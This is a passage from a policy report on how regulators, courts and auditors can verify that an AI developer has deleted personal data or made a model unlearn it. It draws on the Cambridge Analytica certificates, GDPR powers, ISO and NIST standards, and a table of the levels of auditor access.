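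The Cambridge Analytica affair shows that a certificate of deletion is weak evidence when nobody checks it. After Facebook learned in 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data, it demanded and received certificates that the data had been destroyed. In March 2018, Facebook said it had received reports that some of the data still existed. The certificates were given to a private company, so the people who gave them risked less than someone who lies to a federal agency. Facebook itself later paid a $5 billion penalty for violating an earlier FTC order on privacy.

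That earlier order had required regular assessments by an outside firm. PricewaterhouseCoopers examined Facebook's privacy controls for the two years up to February 2017, a period that included the discovery of the Cambridge Analytica transfer, and found them effective. An assessor hired to decide whether a company has reasonable procedures may not look for a particular dataset.

Sworn statements work best for facts that the signatory can know, such as "We deleted these four models on 3 March and searched these backup systems." The claim that a model no longer contains the data is partly a technical opinion, and an executive who swears to it because they sincerely believe the result of a poor test isn't committing perjury. A court that accepts a weight edit should therefore require the developer to swear to the method, the data targeted for removal, the tests and all their results, including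 failures, and let an independent expert judge whether the data is gone.

The GDPR relies more on records and inspections than on oaths. A controller must be able to show that it complies. Supervisory authorities can demand information, carry out audits and enter premises to examine equipment. A company that disobeys an authority's order can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer's failure to show what it did counts against it, which partly offsets the difficulty of proving that data remains in a model.

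### Standards and access for auditors

No generally accepted standard seems to exist for certifying that a trained model has unlearned something. In 2025, Xue and colleagues found no standard framework for verification, and in late 2026, Zhou and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked a method both accurate and widely applicable.

A company could follow the existing standards on AI management, data deletion and device wiping and still have a person's phone number in its model's weights. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against it. ISO/IEC 27555 gives guidance on deleting personal data. The US standards agency NIST has guidelines for wiping storage devices, with a sample certificate that records the device, the method and who checked the result. These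 standards are useful for stored files, and the NIST certificate is a good example of a precise statement about procedure.

The GDPR also provides for schemes that certify that a company's processing meets set criteria. One is Europrivacy, which the EDPB approved in 2022 as a European seal. A certificate does not reduce the company's responsibility, and a supervisory authority can still find that the company broke the law.

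Until a standard for unlearning exists, an audit's value depends mainly on what the auditor may examine.

| Access | What an auditor can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public chatbot | Whether prompts bring out the data | Whether a filter is hiding it |
| The model's probabilities, without filters | Whether it favours the real number or passage | Whether further training would restore it |
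| The weights before and after the edit | Internal traces, and recovery after further training or compression | Which data went into the model |
| Training data, code, logs and saved versions | Whether the developer followed the procedure it describes | Copies it has not declared |
| Premises, backups and staff | Whether other copies exist | Copies that nobody finds or mentions |

For case A, an auditor needs the model's weights, or at least its unfiltered probabilities, to check whether anyone could recover the number. For case C, access to training records and storage matters far more than access to the model. Supervisory authorities can already obtain most of this under the GDPR. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate whether the provider complies with that act. A private person or a songwriter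 usually has access only to the public chatbot and would need a court order to get more.

An auditor also needs the data that was supposed to be removed. Nobody can test whether a model still retains a phone number without knowing the number, or repeat a membership test on photographs that no longer exist. A hash is enough to check whether an identical file is still in the dataset, but not to test the model. The developer shouldn't keep a full copy for testing, since that would defeat the deletion. In case A the person can supply the number again for each test. In case C the users could in principle supply their photographs again, but it would be more practical for the FTC to have an independent assessor hold a sample under seal and destroy it after the tests.
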